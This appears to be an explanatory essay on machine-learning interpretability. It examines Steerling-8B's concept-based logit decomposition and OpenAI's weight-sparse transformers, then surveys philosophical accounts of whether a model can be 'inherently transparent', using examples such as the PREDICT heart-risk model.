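There are about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones. Each concept has a fixed list of 4,096 numbers ($K_i$ if labelled, $U_j$ if discovered) and an activation between 0 and 1 ($k_i$ or $u_j$) that measures how strongly it is present at this position. The residual is the part of $h$ that the concepts don't account for.

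The output layer is linear. It computes the logit of token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ and adding up the products, so the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept "criminal law" has an activation of 0.9 and that $K_i \cdot W_y$ is 4 for the token "judge". The concept then adds exactly 3.6 to that token's logit. If the discovered concepts add 1.0 and the residual adds 0.4, the logit is 5.0. We can then calculate, without running an experiment, that switching off "criminal law" while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit to 1.4.

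The labelled concepts come from a library called Atlas, which the team built because no suitable one existed. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the remaining groups, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the finished list of concepts to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

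These labels mark which concepts occur in a passage, but not which words they occur at. The concept loss therefore compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, where $k_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Three tokens with an activation of 0.5 each give a probability of 0.875. In the main training, the model could satisfy a label by placing the concept on almost any word in the passage.

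The discovered concepts have no labels. One additional loss trains them to reproduce what the labelled concepts miss, and another penalises overlap with the labelled ones. Researchers name them after training by looking at which tokens each one makes more probable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. On the company's coherence score, the discovered concepts centre around 0.20 to 0.30 and the labelled ones around 0.35 to 0.45. Naming a concept after training is a post-hoc explanation, even if the concept's effect on the output is known exactly.

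### How much passes through the concepts?

The three parts add up exactly to $h$ because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the same would be true for any set of concepts, even random ones. Researchers could divide the hidden state of an ordinary language model in the same way. Steerling differs because the team randomly removed some of the residual during training, so the model had to learn to predict text with the concepts.

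How far it relies on them is a matter for measurement. Madsen and colleagues calculate the concepts' share of a logit as

$$\frac{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{discovered}|}{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{discovered}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

where each term is that part's total contribution, ignoring its sign. The average was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a further stage with more mathematics and code, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. That leaves 11% to 15% for the residual.

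This measure counts labelled and discovered concepts together, so a model could score highly while hardly using the labelled ones. It can also understate the residual's influence when the concepts' contributions cancel. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, although the residual is half of the final logit of 2.

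Removing the residual from the finished model is a more direct test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this has only a small effect on several benchmarks. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, so every prediction had to go through concepts. The team later compared small models trained with and without a residual, and kept the residual because the models without it performed much worse.

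### What the concepts cost

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%. The developers of the other six used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much transparency lowers performance.

Madsen and colleagues have better evidence from smaller models, which they trained with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. This is partly because the list of concepts stays the same length. The module makes up about 89% of all parameters at the smallest size and 4% in Steerling, and it would make up less than 1% in the largest current models. But a more capable model may need a longer list, and the team hopes to reach millions of concepts.

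The estimate of how much the module reduces performance at 8 billion parameters is also extrapolated, because the team compared Steerling with other developers' models and not with an otherwise identical model without the module. The trend from the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

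Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to several choices: an attribution (a rule for dividing an output among variables), a family of interventions (the changes that people may make to the model or its input), a description of each variable, a tolerance for error $\xi$ and a minimum coverage $\zeta$. Given these choices, the training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions.

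| Condition | Requirement | For concepts in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output | They enter the sum just before the output layer |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within $\xi$ | Exact for changes to the final sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the interventions | Depends on the intervention |
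| Interpretation | The descriptions of the variables are accurate | Partly tested |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | 85% to 89%, including discovered concepts |

Agreement requires $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change the attribution predicts.

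Switching off a concept in the final sum has exactly the predicted effect on the logits, but to steer a whole text towards a subject, the team adds the concept to the hidden state in earlier layers. After the main training, about a third of concepts never activated, however strongly the team added them, because the model had not been trained with such changes. Steering also made the text less fluent. After the team included this kind of steering in training, average scores rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for the presence of the intended concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for the quality of the text, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

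Because this definition of transparency is relative to an audience and a purpose, a model can meet it without being fully understandable. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The layers that produce the hidden state contain most of Steerling's parameters and are as hard to understand as those of other language models.

### Are the names right?

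The team tested the concept library by asking nine people to name 100 concepts from word lists. Each list contained words that are unusually common in passages labelled with the concept, ranked by lift, $P(w \mid c)/P(w)$, which is a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency overall. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw only an incoherent list in 17%.

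Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names that other participants wrote scored 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08. A language model can therefore name a group of related words at least as well as the participants who wrote names.

But the participants judged words from the training text, not the variables inside Steerling. To test the variables, the team asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept makes most probable. The average rating for the final model was 3.81 out of 5. Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects labelled concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. That test treats the labelling model's labels as correct, though the labelling model makes mistakes. When another language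 model rated how well its labels fitted unfamiliar passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5, or roughly "moderately present".

A concept's name can be good but incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still predict the effect of switching the concept off, so nativeness, agreement and validity could all hold, but interpretation would fail. To prevent such leakage, the team at first used the correct labels in the sum instead of the model's own estimates. Once they had phased this out, training to predict text could again push extra information into the concepts. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures this leakage directly. One measures overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, and it rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during the training to follow instructions.

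### Do the concepts drive the output?

A network trained to produce the right labels may also learn concepts that look meaningful to people and satisfy the concept loss while something else determines its answers. For example, the bird classifier could report "black wings" correctly but recognise the species from the background of the photograph.

The sum partly answers this objection. It shows exactly how much each concept adds to a logit, and the test without the residual suggests that the concepts together contain most of the information the model needs. But the sum can't show that a concept means what its name suggests, or how the earlier layers computed its activation.

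Suppose a bank uses such a model to write loan assessments, and a concept named "credit risk" adds 3.6 to the logit of the word "refuse". That figure would be correct, but the sum would look the same whether the concept was active because of the applicant's debts or because of her foreign surname. An examiner looking for discrimination needs to know which it was.

Steerling offers a method called integrated gradients, which helps to some extent. It starts from a version of the input in which a special mask replaces the tokens, moves in small steps to the real input, and adds up how the logit responds to each token. Steerling was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so masked inputs were part of its training throughout, unlike that of most language models. The result could highlight the surname, but it would only give a score for each token, without explaining the steps between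 the input and the logit.

The model's third kind of explanation consists of passages retrieved from the training text. The release announcement presents these as showing where the model's knowledge comes from. The later paper claims only that the passages resemble the output, not that they caused it.

Steerling is therefore most useful to a developer or operator who wants to know which subjects influenced a text and to encourage or suppress them. It would be of little use to the refused applicant, because up to 160 concepts can contribute to a single token, and a list of subjects doesn't give her a reason she can contest.

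### Fewer connections instead of names

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach that needs no concept labels. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one idea across many neurons.

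The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of nodes and the connections between them, that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

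The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the position where the quotation must close.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections in simplified form, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and produces two closing brackets if the average is high, since that suggests a list within a list. With invented numbers, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and one gives 0.05. But two in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The researchers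 predicted this error from the circuit and then found it, both in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Labelling a variable "nested list" would not have revealed this weakness, which comes from how the model calculates the variable.

Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. Keeping the circuits readable is difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. More complicated behaviour would produce much larger circuits, and they accept that some of it may have no simple description.

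The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal signals and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

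A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Weights of zero do nothing, so they need no explanation. Explaining individual weights is still far from understanding how thousands of them work together.

Sparse models are useful to researchers who want to know how a network performs a task and where it will fail, and who have the training and time to trace a circuit. They would be a poor choice for an operator who only wants a chatbot to avoid a certain subject. Steerling lets that operator suppress a concept by name without knowing how the network computes it, but the suppression is only as reliable as the match between the name and what the concept represents in the network.

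## If transparency is relative, does "inherently transparent" still mean anything?

If a model counts as transparent whenever some possible receiver could understand it, every model is transparent, because someone with endless patience and a perfect memory could understand even a neural network. If it counts only when everybody can understand it, no model is transparent, because even a scorecard is opaque to someone who can't add. Either way, the label "inherently transparent" would not distinguish one model from another. Researchers have tried to keep the label useful by basing it on a model's form, the source of its explanations, or a test that its makers must pass. The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that transparency is the right thing to look for.

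### Agreement between a model and its user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a definition that makes the problem precise. They call it inference equivariance. A model is interpretable to a user if the two reach the same conclusion from the same input, once a translation has put the model's symbols into the user's terms. If $m$ is the model, $h$ is the user's own reasoning and $\tau$ is the translation, the condition is

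$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every possible input } x$$

On the left, we run the model and translate its output. On the right, we translate the input first and let the person work out the answer.

Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one output, $Y$. Nobody knows what the symbols stand for until the researchers translate $X_1$ as "one", $X_2$ as "red" and $Y$ as "even".

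| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Model's output $Y$ | Input in the user's terms | User's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | not a one, red | even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | not a one, not red | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a one, not red | not even |

A person who assumes that anything other than a one is a zero agrees with the model in all three rows. But the table leaves out a fourth possible input, a red digit one. The person would call it "not even", but the model might output 1. The condition therefore has to hold for every possible input, including those nobody has seen yet.

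The definition lets us choose both the user and the translation, so any model satisfies it for an imagined user who has memorised the model's complete table of inputs and outputs. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is therefore interpretable in principle, although not every user will find it easy to understand. They add that interpretability comes in degrees, because a user may agree with a model on some inputs and not on others.

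Checking for agreement can be impractical, because with $D$ yes-or-no inputs the full table has $2^D$ rows. The invented lender's card has three questions and eight rows, so an applicant can easily check them all. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ rows, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues propose shrinking the table by using named concepts. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check. But somebody still has to check the network that turns the pixels into concepts.

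These figures assume that the checker can only run the model and compare answers. A scorecard with twenty yes-or-no questions has about a million possible inputs, but a reader who can see that it adds up points needs only twenty numbers and a threshold to work out its answer for every input. So models differ in this respect, even though both kinds count as interpretable in principle.

Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee understanding. The lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment and also has high debt, a young account or both. Suppose a clerk reads the lender's records with the labels for debt and account age swapped. Debt and account age affect the decision in the same way, so she predicts the outcome correctly for all eight combinations. But she tells an applicant with high debt that his account is too young, and he waits a year for nothing. Barbiero and colleagues describe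 a similar mix-up, in which a translator swaps the Latin words for "one" and "zero" and still gets the right answer about evenness. They conclude that developers need a further step to tie each concept to its proper meaning.

### Is transparency a matter of form?

The twenty numbers and the threshold suggest that transparency might lie in a model's form. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take roughly this view in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its connection with scientific knowledge. For example, astronomers use formulas to describe how dark matter is spread around a galaxy. They understand the parameters but can't say why the distribution has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable.

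Interpretability in this sense doesn't depend on the data or the subject. Newton's law of gravity, $F = G\,m_1 m_2 / r^2$, is equally interpretable whether $G$ is $6.67 \times 10^{-11}$ or 1. Physicists can tell from its structure alone that it allows closed orbits. If this is right, "inherently" has a clear meaning. The lender's card would be just as transparent if the same three terms predicted sleep apnea, because only the labels would have changed.

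The claim that particular values hardly matter is more convincing for physicists than for clerks. A card with 3, 2 and 1 points has the same form as one with 2.87, 2.11 and 0.94, but most people can add up only the first in their heads. Gambhir and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a parameter of zero, which removes part of a model. They don't discuss whole numbers, and a physicist with a computer has no reason to care about them.

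A bigger difficulty is that the definition of interpretability itself depends on the receiver. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as a statement "about a user's ability to compute, approximate, or describe the model". They rank model types from proprietary systems at the bottom to simple fitted curves at the top, and warn that the ranking is subjective because users decide what they can interpret. The ranking puts ensembles of decision trees on the interpretable side, although the experiments on schools and house prices used one such ensemble, a random forest, as their black box. They also say that nobody can interpret a model they can't access, however simple it is. By that rule, a secret scorecard becomes interpretable when its owner publishes it, even though its form hasn't changed. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that interpretability is best seen as a modelling choice and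 not as an inherent property.

One could measure a model's form without referring to its audience, but a simple form doesn't guarantee that people can follow the model. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability with description length, the size of the shortest description of a model. A program that plays chess by trying every continuation has a short description but is impossible to follow.

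A model's form still matters because it affects how much a receiver has to know. Anyone who has learned how points add up can use any short scorecard, on any subject, after reading a few numbers. No similar lesson would let people predict the output of an arbitrary large network. The form-based view therefore rules out some models for practically everyone, assuming readers have ordinary memories and know elementary arithmetic.

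### Explanations drawn from the model itself

Sokol and Vogt, who argued that a transparent structure still needs interpreting, classify explanations by where their information comes from, without referring to the receiver. An endogenous explanation comes directly from the model and uses the model's own inputs. An exogenous one comes from a substitute, such as a surrogate model, or describes the data in other terms. The classification doesn't depend on whether the explanation was produced before or after training.

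Post-hoc explanations can be exact, although people often treat "post-hoc" as another word for "unreliable". For example, an algorithm that finds the shortest reason for a decision in a finished tree gives an exact answer. Sokol and Vogt's other examples include the individual conditional expectation plot, which shows how the output for one case changes as one input varies. If we vary the debt of the applicant with a missed payment and a five-year-old account from nothing to 100% of income, her score stays at 3 up to 40% and is 5 from there on. The plot comes from running the lender's own model, so the scores it shows are the ones the model actually gives.

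However, the same procedure works on a neural network. If a lender runs its network with the applicant's debt at each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, it gets 101 exact results. The distinction applies to explanations, and any model that people can run has some endogenous ones, so having them can't be what makes a model inherently transparent.

Some philosophers would be content with that. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli applies the word "interpretable" to explanations, and observes that explanations of opaque systems are often interpretable without being backed by a fuller, faithful account of how the network computes its predictions. Zerilli argues that this is broadly the right approach. An interpretable explanation in this sense can come from a substitute for the model and can accompany a black box, so its interpretability tells us little about the model.

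Sokol and Vogt draw a second, more helpful distinction between explanations that use a model's structure and parameters and those that only probe it by changing inputs and recording outputs. From the network's 101 results, a reader can't be certain how it would treat a debt of 40.5%, or an applicant with a newer account. The card's rule settles both cases, because the reader can see that there is a single step at 40% and that a young account always adds one point. One could therefore call a model inherently transparent if its structure supplies what people need to know, without probing. But what they need to know depends on their goal, as in the means-end account of explanation, and whether they can get it from the structure depends on who they are.

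### A claim and evidence for every part

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) accept from the start that transparency depends on who receives the explanation, but they still look for a test that people can apply. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in a certain language, for a certain audience and purpose. They call a model explainable if at least one such representation is accurate, can be understood by the audience and serves the purpose.

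To test this, they draw the model as a network of steps, each of which receives numbers from earlier steps and passes on a result. Regressions, trees and neural networks can all be drawn this way. The makers divide the network into parts and annotate each part with a hypothesis, which is a comprehensible claim about what the part does, and evidence that the claim is true. For example, if a part computes $f(\text{age}) = b(\text{age} - 50)^2$ with $b$ above zero, the hypothesis might be that risk is lowest at 50 and rises on both sides, and the evidence could be a short calculation. If a part is too complicated for a calculation, the makers can run experiments, such as removing the part and observing what changes.

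Merry and colleagues point out that people can understand a hypothesis without following its evidence. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing the heart, while relying on a pharmacologist to evaluate the clinical trials. They also note that feature attributions don't count as explanations on this account, because a list of important inputs doesn't describe what the model does with them. The list can only be evidence for a hypothesis about that.

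The test requires two kinds of coverage. Structural coverage means that every step has an annotation explaining it, and compositional coverage means that further annotations explain how the parts combine, up to the model as a whole. The second is needed because the same parts can combine in different ways. If one part of a model gives 2 for a patient's age and another gives 3 for her blood pressure, the result is 5 if the model adds them and 6 if it multiplies them. If an explanation has both kinds of coverage and every claim in it is valid, Merry and colleagues call the model inherently explainable. They call it "explained" only once somebody has produced and verified such an explanation.

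### The explanation of PREDICT

Their worked case is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. Its developers fitted it to records of 401,752 patients, 15,386 of whom had such an event. There are separate versions for women and men, each with twelve predictors and three interactions. The risk is

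$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\exp(\eta)}$$

where $S$ is the chance that a reference patient gets through five years without an event, and $\eta$ is the sum of the contributions from the patient's own characteristics. For women, $S$ is 0.9832. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol who has never smoked and is at the reference value for everything else has $\eta = 0$, so her risk is about 1.7%.

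Each predictor has one annotation. According to the smoking annotation, current smokers have a 66–86% higher risk than people who have never smoked. It cites as evidence the model's hazard ratios, the factors by which characteristics multiply the rate of events. The ratio for women who smoke is 1.86, which raises the reference woman's risk from 1.7% to 3.1%. Diabetes at average age has a ratio of 1.72.

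To find the risk for a woman who smokes and has diabetes, the reader has to know how the two predictors combine. Merry and colleagues group the predictors into demographics, measurements such as blood pressure, behaviour and illnesses, and treatments. They explain each group and then the whole. Contributions add up inside $\eta$, so hazard ratios multiply. This woman therefore has $1.86 \times 1.72 = 3.2$ times the reference rate, and a risk of about 5.3%. A reader who added the two increases, 86% and 72%, would get 2.58 times the reference rate instead.

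Merry and colleagues drafted this explanation with an AI tool, checked it by hand against the original publications and concluded that PREDICT passes. The published version contains mistakes, though. It says that ex-smokers have a 15–25% higher risk, but the ratios it gives as evidence are 1.09 and 1.08, an increase of 8–9%. It also says that diabetes about doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at 70. The coefficients printed beneath that claim give different figures for women, whose average age in the data was 56.1:

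$$\exp\big(0.544 - 0.0223 \times (40 - 56.1)\big) \approx 2.5$$

The same calculation for age 70 gives about 1.3.

The explanation also combines the parts incorrectly. PREDICT has a term that weakens the effect of blood pressure in patients who take medicine for it. The explanation includes this term in full under both blood pressure and medication, then adds the two groups together. For a treated woman whose pressure is 20 points above average, the term is $-0.0043 \times 20 = -0.086$. Counting it twice makes her hazard about 8% lower than the one PREDICT computes.

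These faults are in the explanation, not the model. They could be corrected in an afternoon, and PREDICT probably is explainable in the intended sense. But the test first requires every claim to be valid, so the published explanation doesn't yet meet its own standard. Merry and colleagues include readers among the people who verify the explanation. Readers can find the mistakes easily because each claim appears next to its evidence, whereas a vague statement that PREDICT is "interpretable" would have given them nothing to check.

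Some claims go beyond what the evidence could show. Women who take medicine to lower their blood pressure have a hazard ratio of 1.40. The annotation says this is because doctors prescribe the medicine to people who are already at higher risk. That is surely the main reason, but no coefficient in PREDICT can establish it, because it is a fact about doctors. Merry and colleagues require evidence only about the model's behaviour and accept that an inherently explainable model may be completely wrong about the world.

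### A long regression and a sparse network

The test is supposed to explain why some models usually called transparent don't deserve the label. Merry and colleagues consider a linear regression with 10,000 inputs. Each part is easy to annotate, since each input contributes its weight times its value. The combination is harder to annotate. One could write "all 10,000 inputs add up", which is true but doesn't tell people which inputs matter or why the model made a particular prediction. If the inputs fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medicines, the makers could explain them group by group, as with PREDICT. If a program generated the inputs, there may be no such groups.

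Merry and colleagues concede that the one-line combination is formally valid. The long regression formally achieves both kinds of coverage and fails only because most audiences would learn nothing useful from the result. The verdict therefore depends entirely on the audience and the purpose.

They expect sparse neural networks to do better than dense ones. In a dense network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so nothing in the structure shows where one meaningful part ends and another begins. Their example has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, with $64 + 256 + 16 = 336$ connections. That makes $2^{336}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{101}$, possible sets of connections, and they argue that searching these for meaningful parts is hopeless. In a sparse network, where a neuron might connect to only three others, the connections suggest a boundary.

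The argument about boundaries is plausible, but the enormous number adds little to it. A regression with 10,000 inputs has $2^{10{,}000}$ sets of connections, yet its parts are trivial to find. A sparse network with 336 connections has exactly as many sets as the dense one. Merry and colleagues also don't apply the test to any sparse network. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's sparse models of Python code, but the three circuits that researchers interpreted by hand each cover a single task, and the test would require claims about everything else the model does. A sparse network could pass where a long regression fails, but nobody has shown this for a sparse network of useful size.

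### Whose standards does the test apply?

The test requires the audience to understand the hypotheses and to accept the method of verification as adequate. If the audience didn't have to understand the hypotheses, any model could pass. The makers could treat a whole neural network as one part, describe it by its own formula and prove the description by pointing at the formula. The user who has memorised the table relies on the same trick.

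Merry and colleagues wrote their annotations of PREDICT for academics in computing who have worked with predictive models. If the annotations succeed, they show that PREDICT is explainable to those academics. A patient deciding whether to start taking tablets is a different audience with a different purpose, and would need different claims. Merry and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the test doesn't measure how good or useful an explanation is. The five conditions that the developers of Steerling-8B set for their language model are also relative, since somebody has to choose the permitted changes and the tolerance for error.

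Failing the test also proves very little. Merry and colleagues define a model as inherently explainable "iff" (if and only if) a complete explanation of this kind exists, but when they present the test, they insist that passing is sufficient and not necessary. A model that fails might still be explainable in some other way, or its makers might not have found the right parts. The test can support a claim that a model is inherently transparent, but it can't show that a dense network isn't. Merry and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, which is reasonable, since a lender knows its own model better than a regulator does.

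Under their approach, transparency still depends on a receiver, as opacity does in Humphreys's definition, but people have to state who the receiver is. Others can then test whether the claims are true and whether the named audience understands them.

### Should we drop the idea?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, would see these difficulties as a sign that the search is misguided. She argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few terms, captures the concept. She also argues that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want decisions that are justified or free of discrimination, and reading the model is only one way to get them. She thinks researchers who call opacity "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself and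 overlook the others.

Knowing how a model works may not provide the justification people want. Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. That description could be accurate in every detail without giving a reason for the answer.

Krishnan's argument is strongest on discrimination. The lender's card doesn't show how refusals are distributed across groups, so an auditor needs records of decisions, and with those she can check a black box just as well. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give a starker example in *Justifiability and AI*. An algorithm puts 100 patients in a queue for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients who are over 50 and in poor health, and the last 50 go to black patients who are in their twenties and in good health. Almost anybody would object to this queue without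 looking inside the algorithm, though Babic and colleagues admit that someone might try to defend it if a fair lottery had assigned the places.

Babic and colleagues want organisations to justify how their systems distribute benefits and harms. They compare this with an appeal court, which examines the reasons a judge gave rather than trying to discover what actually motivated the judge. People can also trust what they don't understand. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it.

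The comparison with courts has a weakness when a lender refuses a loan. The lender could give a good justification, such as the applicant's heavy debt, when its model actually refused her because of her postcode. The Court of Justice of the European Union asks for the procedure and principles that a company actually applied, so a good reason that played no part in the decision wouldn't be enough. The applicant also needs to know which entries in her file affected the decision so that she can tell which mistakes are worth disputing.

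Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it gives no reason to stop defining interpretability. They try to supply the missing definition by separating explanation, understanding and interpretation, which researchers often confuse. They argue that a neural network is always explainable, because a complete account of its calculations is still an explanation, however long it is. Added complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, though how much harder depends on the person. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In their example, a doctor who reads that "v" affects the classification of a breast scan learns more once somebody replaces "v" with "radiologically white tissue".

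This answers the complaint about vagueness quite well, but it doesn't justify the label "inherently transparent". If all networks are explainable, explainability doesn't distinguish a scorecard from a black box. They must differ instead in how much interpretation people need to understand the explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues agree that this varies between an engineer and a radiologist.

Krishnan's conclusion is milder than her title. Pedeferri quotes her as saying that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". A position close to hers keeps the concept and ties it to particular aims. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model works for new patients and to help clinicians make good decisions with it. Gambhir and colleagues similarly advise physicists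 to decide in advance what they would do differently after interpreting a model and, if the answer is "nothing", to ask whether they need to interpret it.

Pursuing an aim directly works well when people know what to look for, but an example from Babic and colleagues unintentionally shows how it can fail when they don't. To argue that transparency doesn't create trust, they imagine a fair and readable algorithm for allocating organs, with one absurd rule that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They are right that reading it would destroy people's trust. But anyone who read the algorithm would see the rule at once, while an auditor who compared outcomes by race, age and income would probably never find it, because nobody would think to record the colour of patients' cars. Babic and colleagues still favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions where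 feasible.
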